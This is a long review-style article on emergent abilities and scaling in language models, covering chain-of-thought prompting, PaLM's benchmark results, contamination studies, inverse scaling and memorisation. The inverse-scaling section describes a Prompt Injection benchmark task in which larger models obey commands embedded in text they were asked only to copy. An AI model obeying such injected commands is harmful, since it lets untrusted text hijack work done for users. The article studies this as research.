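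The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention. Each attention layer in a transformer has several heads, which each draw on their own selection of earlier tokens. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, some focused on the preceding token and others on the token to be copied. Baherwani and colleagues took these patterns from the version of the model saved just after the jump and imposed them on the version saved just before it. Changing up to 16 heads recovered most of the missing performance, so the earlier version already had nearly everything else the task required.

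The researchers tested this on an artificial task with a known correct pattern. A small network normally learned the task in abrupt steps, separated by long periods of no progress. When they biased its attention towards the correct pattern, it learned smoothly and almost at once. Larger models may therefore acquire such skills sooner because they are better at finding the pattern. Consistent with this, adding attention heads helped on the artificial tasks.

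Berti and colleagues would count an internal mechanism as better evidence of emergence than a steep curve, provided that it explains the ability and that altering it changes the model's behaviour. So far such evidence covers a handful of mostly simple skills. In 2022 Jason Wei, who co-wrote *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, listed 137 emergent abilities, and nobody has tested most of them in this way.

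### Is there a size below which an ability is impossible?

For some tasks, a network can be too small in principle. Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, studied puzzles such as "a = 3. b = a. c = b. c = ?", where the answer lies at the end of a chain of links. To answer immediately, the model has to gather the whole chain at the position of the final token. Each attention layer can at most triple the length of chain gathered at a position, so a chain of D links needs at least log₃(2D) layers. A chain of five links needs at least three layers, and a chain of 14 needs at least four. The proof assumes that a position can take information only from positions with which it already shares some, and that it takes everything they hold.

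Muşat presents this as a strong counterargument to the mirage view, and it is right in principle that no change of scoring can let a network solve a chain too long for its layers. But the minimum number of layers is far too low to explain the jumps in the catalogue. The smallest GPT-3 model has 12 layers, which by this formula would allow chains of more than 250,000 links. Practical limits are surely much tighter, but they depend on training as well as depth. In Muşat's own experiments, networks with one to eight layers all failed on chains of three links when training rewarded only the final answer, but those with enough layers succeeded when training also rewarded the intermediate links.

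The thresholds in the catalogue have turned out not to be minimum sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* warned that this might happen, and gave the example of following written instructions, which seemed to need 68 billion parameters until other researchers achieved it with an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design. Du and colleagues point out that a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU. Smaller models may also be able to do the Word in Context task. PaLM 540B was the first of these models to succeed at it, but this shows only that the others failed with the text and methods their developers used.

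### Could anyone have predicted the jumps?

Schaeffer and colleagues' formula suggests that a researcher could predict a jump by measuring how the probability of a correct token grows in small models, then calculating the score for whole answers. They came close to this in their arithmetic tests, but they predicted how existing models would do under a different score. They didn't forecast a larger model's result before it was trained.

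The falling loss on LaMDA's six tasks showed that small models were changing, but it also didn't let the researchers predict the size at which accuracy would start to rise. A known loss threshold is more useful, because a scaling law then gives the combinations of parameter count and amount of text that will reach it. But finding the threshold requires at least one model that has crossed it, and Du and colleagues warn that there may be no further thresholds at lower losses.

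If success also varies with the random seed, a forecast has to include both the share of runs that will acquire the ability and the score of those that do. Developers can train small models enough times to estimate both, but they usually train the largest models only once, so even an accurate forecast of the odds would leave the result of that run uncertain.

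## Did reasoning and code generation come from parameter count?

Google described PaLM's results in reasoning and computer programming as breakthroughs. PaLM had more parameters than any earlier dense model, but it also benefited from a new style of prompt on the reasoning tests and from further training on Python code for some of the programming tests.

### Writing out the steps

Chain-of-thought prompting is a form of few-shot prompting in which the solved examples show the working as well as the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a school arithmetic problem that asks how many apples a cafeteria has after starting with 23, using 20 to make lunch and buying 6 more. The model answered 27 when the example in the prompt gave only an answer. When the example included working, the model wrote that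 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

Written steps can help because a transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token. To answer immediately, the model has to do the whole calculation in one pass through its layers. If it writes down the 3 first, that number becomes part of its input, and it only has to add 6. The model can write more steps for a longer problem, and so spend more computation on it.

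Extra computation doesn't fully explain the benefit, though. Wei and colleagues tested altered prompts with the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA on GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 word problems that need only basic arithmetic. LaMDA solved 6.5% of them when the examples gave only answers and 14.3% when they included written steps. It solved 6.4% when the steps were replaced with a row of dots, which added tokens but no content. It solved 6.1% when the steps came after the answer, so the steps weren't helping simply by activating relevant knowledge. Equations alone gave 5.4%, although they helped on easier problems whose wording translates directly into a sum.

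The style of the steps mattered less on GSM8K. Examples by three different writers gave scores from 14.3% to 17.6%, and a deliberately terse version gave 11.1%. In another task, the model had to say whether a coin was still heads up after several people had or hadn't flipped it. One writer's examples gave 99.6% on this task, and another's gave 71.4%. The choice of prompt can therefore affect scores as much as a large difference in model size.

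### PaLM's scores on school mathematics

Narang and Chowdhery report that PaLM solved 58% of GSM8K with eight examples in its prompt. The previous record was 55%, set by a GPT-3 model that had trained on 7,500 similar problems. That model also used a calculator and a verifier, a second model that picks the most promising of several attempted solutions. Children aged 9 to 12, the intended audience for the problems, solve about 60% on average.

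Wei and colleagues report that PaLM scored 56.9% when it did its own arithmetic and 58.6% when a program redid the sums it had written, so Google's figure probably relies on a calculator too. The lead over GPT-3 is small, and on a test of 1,319 problems like GSM8K, chance alone can easily move a score by a point or two. The more notable result is that PaLM reached this level from eight examples, without any training aimed at the test.

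Wei and colleagues also tested smaller models, with and without written steps:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Answers only (%) | Written steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA | 137 | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 8 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| Codex | not disclosed | 19.7 | 63.1 |

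The GPT-3 models here are versions that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, and their sizes are Wei and colleagues' best guess.

Prompts with written steps slightly lowered the scores of the smallest models in the table and greatly raised those of the largest. Size mattered within the PaLM family, but so did the prompt. With written steps, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM solved far more problems than the 540-billion-parameter model did without them.

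Some of PaLM's jump in scores may again come from all-or-nothing scoring. If every problem took four independent steps, the three models would need to get about 45%, 74% and 87% of the steps right to reach their scores with written steps.

To see what the larger model did better, Wei and colleagues read 45 wrong solutions by the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. Twenty misinterpreted the problem, 18 left out a step, and seven had other faults such as repetition. One problem was to find how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from a 4-foot wire. The smaller model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The larger model converted the length to 48 inches, divided by 6 and correctly answered 8.

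The largest PaLM corrected a substantial share of all three kinds of error. This result somewhat overstates its advantage, because the sample contained only problems that the smaller model had got wrong and so excluded any on which the larger model did worse.

### When do written steps start to help?

Wei and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting improves performance only in models with around 100 billion parameters. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* gives lower thresholds of 68 billion for mathematical problems with LaMDA and 62 billion for StrategyQA with PaLM. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a pear would sink in water, that require several facts to answer.

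Wei and colleagues' own results show gains in much smaller models on some tasks. With written steps, the 8-billion-parameter PaLM's score rose from 55.1% to 75.2% on judging whether statements about sports were plausible, from 4.2% to 15.8% on a set of multi-step arithmetic problems easier than GSM8K, and from 2.6% to more than 18% on joining the last letters of two names. The larger PaLM models reached about 85% and 99% on the last-letter task.

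Written steps did not help even the largest model on very easy problems. PaLM 540B scored 94.1% on one-step problems with or without them in the examples. Small models often wrote steps that were fluent but illogical, and some of their solutions never reached an answer. Written steps therefore seem to help when a problem is too hard to solve at once but the model can manage each step. If so, the size at which the prompt starts to work depends on how reliably a model can carry out the steps of a particular task, so there is no reason to expect the same threshold for every task.

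### Explaining jokes

Google also showed PaLM explaining jokes, including one about a whale, when given a prompt with two examples of explained jokes. The jokes didn't appear on the web, so PaLM couldn't have copied its explanations from there. Explaining a joke well requires knowledge of the world, an understanding of wordplay and several connected inferences.

The joke example is weaker evidence than the mathematics scores. Google's announcement presents a successful explanation but doesn't include the number of failed attempts or any explanations of the same jokes by the smaller PaLM models. The example therefore shows that the largest model could sometimes explain a new joke well, but not how reliably it could do so or whether the ability depended on its size.

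Even good explanations don't show what kind of process produced them. Wei and colleagues likewise say that in mathematics, written steps that resemble human thought don't settle whether the network is actually reasoning.

### Memorised answers and brittle methods

A model might also score well on GSM8K because the problems, or close copies of them, were in its training text. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* by commissioning 1,205 new problems in the same style, written by people without help from language models. The researchers called the set GSM1k and kept it private so that developers couldn't train on it.

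The comparison works only if the two sets are equally difficult. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two language models that predated GSM8K also scored about the same on both sets. A much lower score on the new problems would therefore suggest that a model had an unfair advantage on the old ones.

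Some models scored lower, by up to 8 percentage points. Most sizes of Microsoft's Phi models and of the French company Mistral's models showed drops, while the leading models showed little or none. Models with larger drops tended to assign higher probability to the text of the original test problems, which suggests partial memorisation, but the rank correlation was weak, at 0.36. Developers might also have chosen training material that resembled the test or kept whichever version of a model scored best on it.

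Even the models with large drops could solve many new problems. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K but still solved more than half of the new problems. Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters, did about as well. Memorised answers can't account for Phi-2's performance. Zhang and colleagues did find one sign that size helps models generalise. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company seems unlikely to have kept test problems out of only that model's training text.

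In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could handle small changes to familiar problems. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and created 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Changing the numbers affected scores more than changing the names. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than they did on average on the new versions. The drop was negligible for both GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, so a small model could be as stable as a much larger one on this test.

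Mirzadeh and colleagues also point out that scores varied between the 50 sets. The best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 points apart for Phi-3.5-mini. They argue that the scores of a pupil who understood the mathematics wouldn't vary so much. But chance alone could produce gaps of this size. If a model had an 80% chance of solving each problem, its scores on sets of 100 would have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets would typically be about 18 points apart. Such a model would be no less reliable than its average score already implied. The drop in the average is better evidence of a weakness, although every model saw the same 100 original problems, which might have been slightly easier than the new versions.

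Scores fell further on longer problems. In one template, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. A harder version lowers the rate again, to $0.30, after 25 minutes, so the hour costs $24. The hardest also takes 25% off any bill above $10, which reduces the cost to $18. As the researchers added conditions, accuracy fell at an increasing rate. They take this as support for the view that models match problems to patterns from training instead of reasoning formally. The added conditions may also be harder to handle than the earlier ones, since the last requires a comparison and a percentage.

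Their most striking result came from adding details that shouldn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Irrelevant details of this kind lowered the scores of every model tested, in one case by more than 65%.

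One possible reply is that school problems rarely contain irrelevant details, so a model trained on them may learn to use every number. In the kiwi problem, the models did the arithmetic correctly but wrongly assumed that the size of the kiwis mattered. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that training text of this kind may be part of the cause. But most models still did badly when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question, all without the irrelevant detail, though some of the weaker models improved considerably.

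The two studies are compatible, because a model can learn methods that work on new problems, as Zhang and colleagues found, and still apply them unreliably or use them where they don't apply. Both studies tested models available in 2024. Reported GSM8K scores for leading models were already above 95% by June of that year, so the failures described here may not apply to newer systems.

### PaLM's programming results

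Only 5% of PaLM's training text was code, about 39 billion tokens across all programming languages. Narang and Chowdhery report that its few-shot performance on code still matched that of Codex 12B, a 12-billion-parameter OpenAI model trained further on code, with 50 times less Python in PaLM's training data. They take this as evidence that larger models are more sample-efficient, meaning they need fewer examples to reach a given level of skill. In their view, larger models transfer more of what they learn from other programming languages and ordinary text.

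The comparison can't isolate the effect of size. PaLM had 45 times as many parameters as Codex 12B, but it was also trained with far more compute. A GPT-3 model of similar size to Codex 12B used 2.3 × 10²² FLOP before any extra training on code, less than a hundredth of PaLM's total. PaLM's training data also included code in other languages and web pages that may have discussed programming, and its vocabulary preserved the spaces that mark the structure of a Python program. Any of these differences could have reduced the amount of Python it needed.

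A better test would compare models of different sizes trained on the same text. Google had three such PaLM models, but its announcement gives programming results only for the largest. Even if the sample-efficiency explanation is right, PaLM needed much more compute in exchange for needing less Python. That tradeoff is most attractive for a language or task with little available training text.

Google then trained PaLM further on Python to produce PaLM-Coder. On DeepFix, a test of repairing C programs that don't compile, PaLM-Coder got 82.1% of the programs to compile, compared with 71.7% for the previous best system. Since the extra training was in Python and the test was in C, some of the skill must have come from the original training or carried over between languages.

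DeepFix is a limited test of programming, because a program that compiles may still do the wrong thing. For example, deleting a faulty line can make a program compile without restoring what the line was supposed to do. The announcement also gives no result for a smaller PaLM with the same extra training, so we can't tell how much of the improvement over earlier systems came from size and how much came from training on code.

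### A search for sudden gains in programming

O'Brien, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering*, looked for sudden improvements in CodeGen, a family of models for programming. They tested models with 350 million, 2.7 billion, 6.1 billion and 16.1 billion parameters. The models had to fix bugs in Java, translate Java into C#, and describe program changes in English, with 100 cases for each task.

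The researchers fitted a straight line to the four scores for each task and prompt, and measured how far the scores lay from it. They would have treated a typical deviation above 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1, as evidence of emergence. They found no sudden improvement on any task. Scores mostly rose slowly with size, and the choice of prompt made more difference than size did. With one bug-fixing prompt, the largest model did much worse than the smaller ones on a modified version of the test, because it wrote comments instead of code.

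These results are weak evidence against sudden gains because the models could barely do the tasks. In bug fixing with the original test cases, the best combination of model and prompt produced the exact expected answer in only about 1% of cases. Scores for describing changes were close to zero at every size. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that a jump might occur above 16.1 billion parameters, where many of the reported jumps occurred.

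The statistical test would also have missed very large jumps. Suppose the three smaller models had solved none of the problems and the largest had solved 65%. Because the largest model is so much bigger than the others, the fitted line would tilt towards its score. The typical deviation would then be just under 0.10, and the test would have classified the jump as predictable growth.

### Models of similar size with different training

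Factors other than parameter count can matter a lot. With written steps, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM solved 29.9% of GSM8K, while the 68-billion-parameter LaMDA solved 8.2%. Parameter count can't explain this gap, since the smaller model did better. PaLM's training used a little over twice as much compute as LaMDA's. The differences in training text and digit encoding that may explain PaLM's lead on some BIG-bench tasks may also have helped here, and Narang and Chowdhery suspect that the digit encoding helped.

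GPT-3 and LaMDA differed even more. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, solved 46.9%, while LaMDA, with 137 billion, solved 14.3%. OpenAI had trained this version of GPT-3 further to follow instructions, which may have helped it use the examples. Codex, which had extra training on code, solved 63.1%. Training on code may help a model reason in explicit steps, since a program also breaks a task into steps, but that benefit can't be separated from the effect of parameter count without knowing the size of Codex.

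Post-training doesn't automatically make a small model good at mathematics. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* notes that after OpenAI trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on human feedback, people preferred its answers to those of much larger models. But what is probably the same model solved only 0.5% of GSM8K problems in Wei and colleagues' tests, even with written steps in its prompt.

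Training on the steps can have a much larger effect. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* reports that written intermediate steps helped a LaMDA model with 40 million parameters add eight-digit numbers after training on examples of such steps. That model is less than a thousandth of the size at which chain-of-thought prompting began to help LaMDA with word problems. Addition is a narrower task than word problems because the same procedure works every time, but the result shows that a small model can learn to use written steps through training even if it can't pick up the method from a prompt.

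Developers can also train models to reason without providing a worked solution for every problem. In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a model writes many solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its o1 models to reason at length.

Reinforcement learning of this kind needs a model that sometimes succeeds, but the success rate can be low. A model that solves a problem in 4% of independent attempts has a 98% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Training may therefore be able to start from an ability too weak to show up in an ordinary test score. So the size at which a model first does well from a prompt is a poor guide to the smallest size at which training could produce the same ability.

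Rewarding correct answers can also reward faulty reasoning, because a model can reach the right answer by wrong steps. This seems uncommon on GSM8K, where Wei and colleagues examined 50 correct answers from LaMDA and found sound working in nearly all of them. They warn that lucky answers are much more likely on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. Developers can reduce the problem by training a second model to judge each step, but this may introduce other biases. Zhang and colleagues found that a Mistral model trained with such a judge was among those whose scores fell most on new problems. They suggest that the judge may have passed on information about the correct solutions to the original test.

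Reasoning training also didn't immediately fix the weaknesses that Mirzadeh and colleagues found. Like Llama 3 8B, o1-mini made the kiwi mistake, and o1-preview, a stronger model in the same series, also scored significantly lower when problems contained irrelevant details.

Wei and colleagues' scores give a rough estimate of how much PaLM's size contributed to its GSM8K performance. The 62-billion-parameter model solved 9.6% of the problems when the examples in its prompt gave only answers. Using the 540-billion-parameter model with the same prompt added 8.3 points, while adding written steps to the smaller model's examples added 20.3. Making both changes added 47.3 points, 18.7 more than the sum of the separate gains. About two-fifths of the total improvement therefore depended on having both the larger model and the better prompt. The gains that came with size also reflect an 8.7-fold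 increase in training compute.

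## What fails to improve, or gets worse, in larger models?

Larger models score higher on most tests but lower on some, even though their training loss has improved. Researchers call this decline inverse scaling. It can happen because, in pre-training, a model learns only to predict text, and the most likely continuation of a text is sometimes the wrong answer to the question it contains.

### A contest for tasks with falling scores

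In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe a public contest they held to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Each entry had to include at least 300 questions with answers, and graphs of how GPT-3 models of different sizes scored on them. The organisers then tried the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, to rule out tasks that merely exploited quirks of GPT-3. Because better models would also score lower on a task with a faulty answer key, the organisers had people answer a sample of questions from each winning task, and their answers matched the key at least 98% of the time.

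The contest drew 99 entries, and 11 won prizes of $5,000 each. Nobody won a larger prize, partly because the entries didn't show convincingly that the failures would matter in real use. Since entrants were looking for tasks on which larger models score worse, the winning tasks show that inverse scaling exists but not how common it is.

### Why a better predictor can score lower

McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes, one of which is that familiar text conflicts with the instructions. This happens in four of the tasks. In Memo Trap, for example, the model has to end the line "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", but a model that knows the proverb well will tend to choose "fonder". In Resisting Correction, the model has to copy a sentence containing a mistake without fixing it. In Redefine, the model has to use a symbol's new meaning, so if π is redefined as 462, its first digit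 is 4. In Prompt Injection, the model has to repeat or capitalise sentences, one of which is itself a command, such as to list the Seven Dwarves, and the model fails if it obeys that command.

In four other tasks, a model can mistakenly do an easier task instead. NeQA adds the word "not" to ordinary multiple-choice questions, so the right completion of "A beagle is not a type of" is "pigeon", not "dog". A small model answers at random, while a larger one may have learned what a beagle is but miss the "not". In Sig Figs, the model must round a number to a given number of significant figures, and the wrong option rounds it to that many decimal places. Pattern Match Suppression requires the model to break a repeating pattern, and Into the Unknown requires it to choose new information that would help explain an event over information it already has.

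In two tasks, the solved examples in the prompt are correct but misleading. In Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether a bet was sensible given its odds. All the sensible bets in the examples won and all the foolish ones lost, so a model can learn to judge bets only by their results. The final question then describes a sensible bet that lost or a foolish one that won. In Repetitive Algebra, nine examples have the same answer as the final question, but the last example has a different one. Larger models in some families tend to copy that last answer.

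Results on the remaining task, Modus Tollens, may reflect human mistakes in the training text. People often misjudge arguments of the form "If John has a pet, then he has a dog. John doesn't have a dog. Therefore, John doesn't have a pet." High scores on this task can mean very little, though, because the right answer is always "yes", so a model that says yes to everything scores 100%.

### PaLM reversed most of the declines

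The largest model in the contest had 280 billion parameters. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, gave the same tasks to three smaller PaLM models and to PaLM 540B, which was trained with more than four times as much compute as any contest model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on ten of the tasks, with the paper's label for each trend. "U-shaped" means that the score falls and then recovers as models grow.

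| Task | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeQA | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | U-shaped |
| Modus Tollens | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | U-shaped |
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | U-shaped |
| Resisting Correction | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | U-shaped |
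| Repetitive Algebra | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | Positive |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | Inverse |
| Into the Unknown | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | Inverse |
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | Inverse |

Prompt Injection, the eleventh task, uses loss instead of accuracy. The four models had losses of 0.3, 1.8, 2.2 and 1.7. Wei and colleagues also label this task inverse. In total, six tasks were U-shaped, four were inverse and one improved throughout.

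These counts make the recovery look more complete than it was. PaLM 540B did better than the 1-billion-parameter model on only three of the eleven tasks. Wei and colleagues count NeQA, Memo Trap and Resisting Correction as U-shaped, but McKenzie and colleagues note that the larger PaLM models still did worse than small ones on these tasks. The labels also involve some judgement, since the loss on Prompt Injection improved at the largest size, much as accuracy on NeQA did.

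However, the 1-billion-parameter model is a poor baseline. Google trained it on only 40 billion tokens, far fewer than the other three models, which partly explains why its scores differ from theirs. Results got worse on six of the eleven tasks between 8 and 62 billion parameters, but only on Redefine between 62 and 540 billion.

Wei and colleagues speculate that an easier competing task explains this pattern, but they didn't test the idea. PaLM 62B scored 29% on NeQA, below the 50% expected from guessing between two options, so it gave the answer to the question without the "not" 71% of the time. A still larger model might take the "not" into account.

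Adding one solved example to the prompt also helped, and none of the four remaining tasks then showed inverse scaling. On Pattern Match Suppression, this depended on the choice of example. PaLM 540B scored 24.4% with a random example for each question, but only 0.2% with the same one throughout. Adding written reasoning steps to that fixed example raised its score to 52.2% and the 8-billion-parameter model's to 87.1%. On Sig Figs, however, written steps cut PaLM 540B's score from 72.8% to 32.5%.

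### Trends that turn around

Falling scores on small models do not reliably predict how larger ones will perform. PaLM's accuracy on Sig Figs fell at each step up to 62 billion parameters. Extending that trend would have given a very low score at 540 billion, but accuracy more than doubled.

Rising scores can mislead in the same way. On Prompt Injection, McKenzie and colleagues found that several model families improved until their training compute reached about 10²¹ FLOP and then got worse. The smallest models probably couldn't repeat or capitalise the sentences reliably. Somewhat larger models could, but the largest also began to follow the injected commands. Some of the highest losses came from models trained further to follow instructions. Obeying injected commands is a security problem for any program that feeds a model text from untrusted sources.

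GPT-4's results were also mixed. It was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens and Repetitive Algebra, but on Memo Trap it scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan et al., 2026) also notes that some tasks improve with scale, others level off and some get worse, so no single simple formula seems to fit them all.

### Tasks on which every model guessed

The 2022 catalogue of emergent abilities lists 45 BIG-bench tasks on which no model, including PaLM 540B, did better than chance. Visual reasoning had the largest share, with eight of its 13 tasks in this group, which is unsurprising for models that process only text. Tasks involving long inputs, repeated interaction, computer code or several steps were also common. More parameters may not remove some of these obstacles. For example, a model that can't take in a whole document will struggle with questions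 about it at any size.

The next model may still succeed, as with Word in Context. Methods other than increasing size may also help. Writing out steps improved results on GSM8K, but that improvement doesn't show that models can now do the multi-step tasks among the 45.

### Memorising the training text

Larger models can store more information, including training text that they can reproduce word for word. This can expose private details or infringe copyright. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) measured this memorisation in GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model the beginning of a passage from its training text, and counted the passage as memorised if the model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly.

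Carlini and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in parameters added 19 percentage points to the share of passages a model had memorised, on a sample weighted towards passages that appeared many times in training. To check that larger models weren't just better at guessing, they gave the same passages to GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on different text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

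McKenzie and colleagues cite this result as 19% more of the training data, but it doesn't apply to the training data as a whole. When Carlini and colleagues chose 1,000-token passages at random, the smallest model completed 4% of them and the largest 7%, a gain of less than two percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. The share also depends on how much of the passage the model is given. On the weighted sample, the largest model completed 33% of passages when given 50 tokens and 65% when given 450.

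How the training text is prepared can affect memorisation more than model size does. Meta's larger OPT models also tended to memorise more, but the 66-billion-parameter OPT had memorised less of GPT-Neo's training text than the smallest GPT-Neo had. Meta had removed duplicates from OPT's training text but had also changed some of the sources, so either could be the reason. In a cleaner comparison of models with 1.5 billion parameters, removing duplicates reduced the share memorised from 3.6% to 1.2% for passages that appeared fewer than 35 times in the original text.

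*Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) also found that memorisation rises with the logarithm of model size in models of about the same four sizes as GPT-Neo. Models of every size memorised fewer of the structurally complex passages when passages had few duplicates, but complexity made almost no difference when they had hundreds.

### More answers, and more wrong ones

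A model can also become more accurate but harder to rely on. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on sums, anagrams, geography, science questions and text editing, with 15 prompt wordings for each task. They classed every response as correct, incorrect or avoidant.

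Larger models with instruction training gave more correct answers than the early models, but they also avoided fewer questions and gave plausible wrong answers much more often. People checking the answers often missed these errors on difficult questions. Users couldn't safely trust the models with easy questions either. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium or hard questions, and no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even on the easiest ones.

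Whether such a model is less reliable depends on the measure. Suppose an early model answers 30% of questions correctly and 20% wrongly and avoids the rest, while a later one answers 60% correctly and 35% wrongly. The later model gives many more wrong answers, but 63% of the answers it gives are right, up from 60%. Avoidance also isn't always a sign of caution, because Zhou and colleagues' category includes responses that fail to address the question, which are common in models without instruction training. Such responses are easy to spot, but they don't show that the model could recognise the limits of its knowledge.

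The study is also weaker evidence about parameter count than its title suggests. Its clearest contrast is between models with and without instruction training. Among the instruction-trained models, the most powerful in each family was correct most often and least affected by changes in wording, but the other measures fluctuated without a clear trend. The drop in avoidance may therefore be due more to instruction training than to size.

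In Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), Pablo Haya Coll of the Autonomous University of Madrid objected that the results were already out of date because the models dated from 2023. He reported that o1-preview did much better on examples from the study that GPT-4 had failed. Andreas Kaltenbrunner of the Open University of Catalonia said that sums and anagrams are especially hard for language models, and he doubted that many people use the models for such tasks. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of examples of the same problems in newer models, including o1-preview and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Haya Coll and Zhou's group both relied on selected examples, which can't show how often newer models fail.

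Other studies measure different aspects of reliability. *Language in vivo vs. in silico* compared three chatbots on judging whether sentences were grammatical. ChatGPT-3.5 did no better than Google's Bard, which the study treats as a smaller model, while ChatGPT-4 clearly beat both. OpenAI hadn't published the sizes of its two models, so this is weak evidence about the effect of parameter count. *Beyond accuracy* ran twelve models three times each on a medical assessment task. Most were highly accurate when they completed it, but several failed entirely on at least one run. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, all the models scored close to the maximum, but models from different families made the same mistakes on the hardest questions, so agreement from a second model may be a poor check on the first.

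## Can a smaller model do what PaLM did?

Models with less than a hundredth of PaLM's parameters now beat it on MMLU and GSM8K. Their developers trained them for longer and on better text, often with help from larger models. Some of these smaller models also write much longer answers. Recalling rare facts still seems to depend on model size.

### From 540 billion parameters to 2 billion

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* tracks the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU. Its chart starts in 2022 with PaLM, at 540 billion parameters, and continues through LLaMA 65B, Llama 2 34B and Mistral 7B. It ends in 2024 with Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, 142 times fewer than PaLM.

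The chart is wrong to start with PaLM as the smallest model above 60% in 2022, because Chinchilla scored 67.5% that year with 70 billion parameters. The reduction in size from Chinchilla to Phi-3-mini is 18-fold, which is still large for two years. The 60% threshold is also well below PaLM's score of 69.3%, so a model can pass it without matching PaLM.

More recent models are smaller still. Alibaba's Qwen Team (2025), in *Qwen3 Technical Report*, gives scores for a family of models trained on 36 trillion tokens each:

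| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | MMLU (%) | GSM8K, written steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 540 | 0.78 | 69.3 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 36 | 73.0 | 87.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 | 36 | 62.6 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 | 36 | 52.8 | 59.6 |

An earlier Alibaba model with 1.5 billion parameters also scored above 60% on MMLU, at 60.9%. In the Qwen3 family, matching PaLM's MMLU score takes between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Even the smallest Qwen3 model, with one nine-hundredth of PaLM's parameters, does slightly better than PaLM on school mathematics. But Google's Gemma 3 1B, a recent small model that the Qwen team tested in the same way, scored 26.3% on MMLU, close to guessing.

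Alibaba's Qwen team reports that its 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model (2026) scored 69.2% on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and that the 0.8-billion-parameter model scored 48.5%, both without extended reasoning.

Test questions in the training text may have inflated some of these scores. Stanford HAI assumes companies' figures are accurate, and the Qwen team tested its own models. Scores fell by up to 8 points on GSM1k, a set of new problems from Zhang and colleagues, and most Phi models were affected. A loss of 8 points on MMLU would put Qwen3-1.7B below 60% and Qwen3-4B at 65%, both below PaLM. But 65% is well above the 62-billion-parameter PaLM's 53.7%. Contamination of that size would change which small model matches PaLM, but it wouldn't explain the overall reduction in model size.

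Faulty questions are probably a smaller problem than the highest published rate implies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that invalid questions range from 2% for MMLU's mathematics to 42% for GSM8K. The 42% can hardly apply to the whole test, because Qwen's largest model gets 94.4% of GSM8K right. Based on the chart's axis label, it appears to be the share of faulty questions among the 50 ranked most suspicious by a detection method.

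### Training a small model for longer

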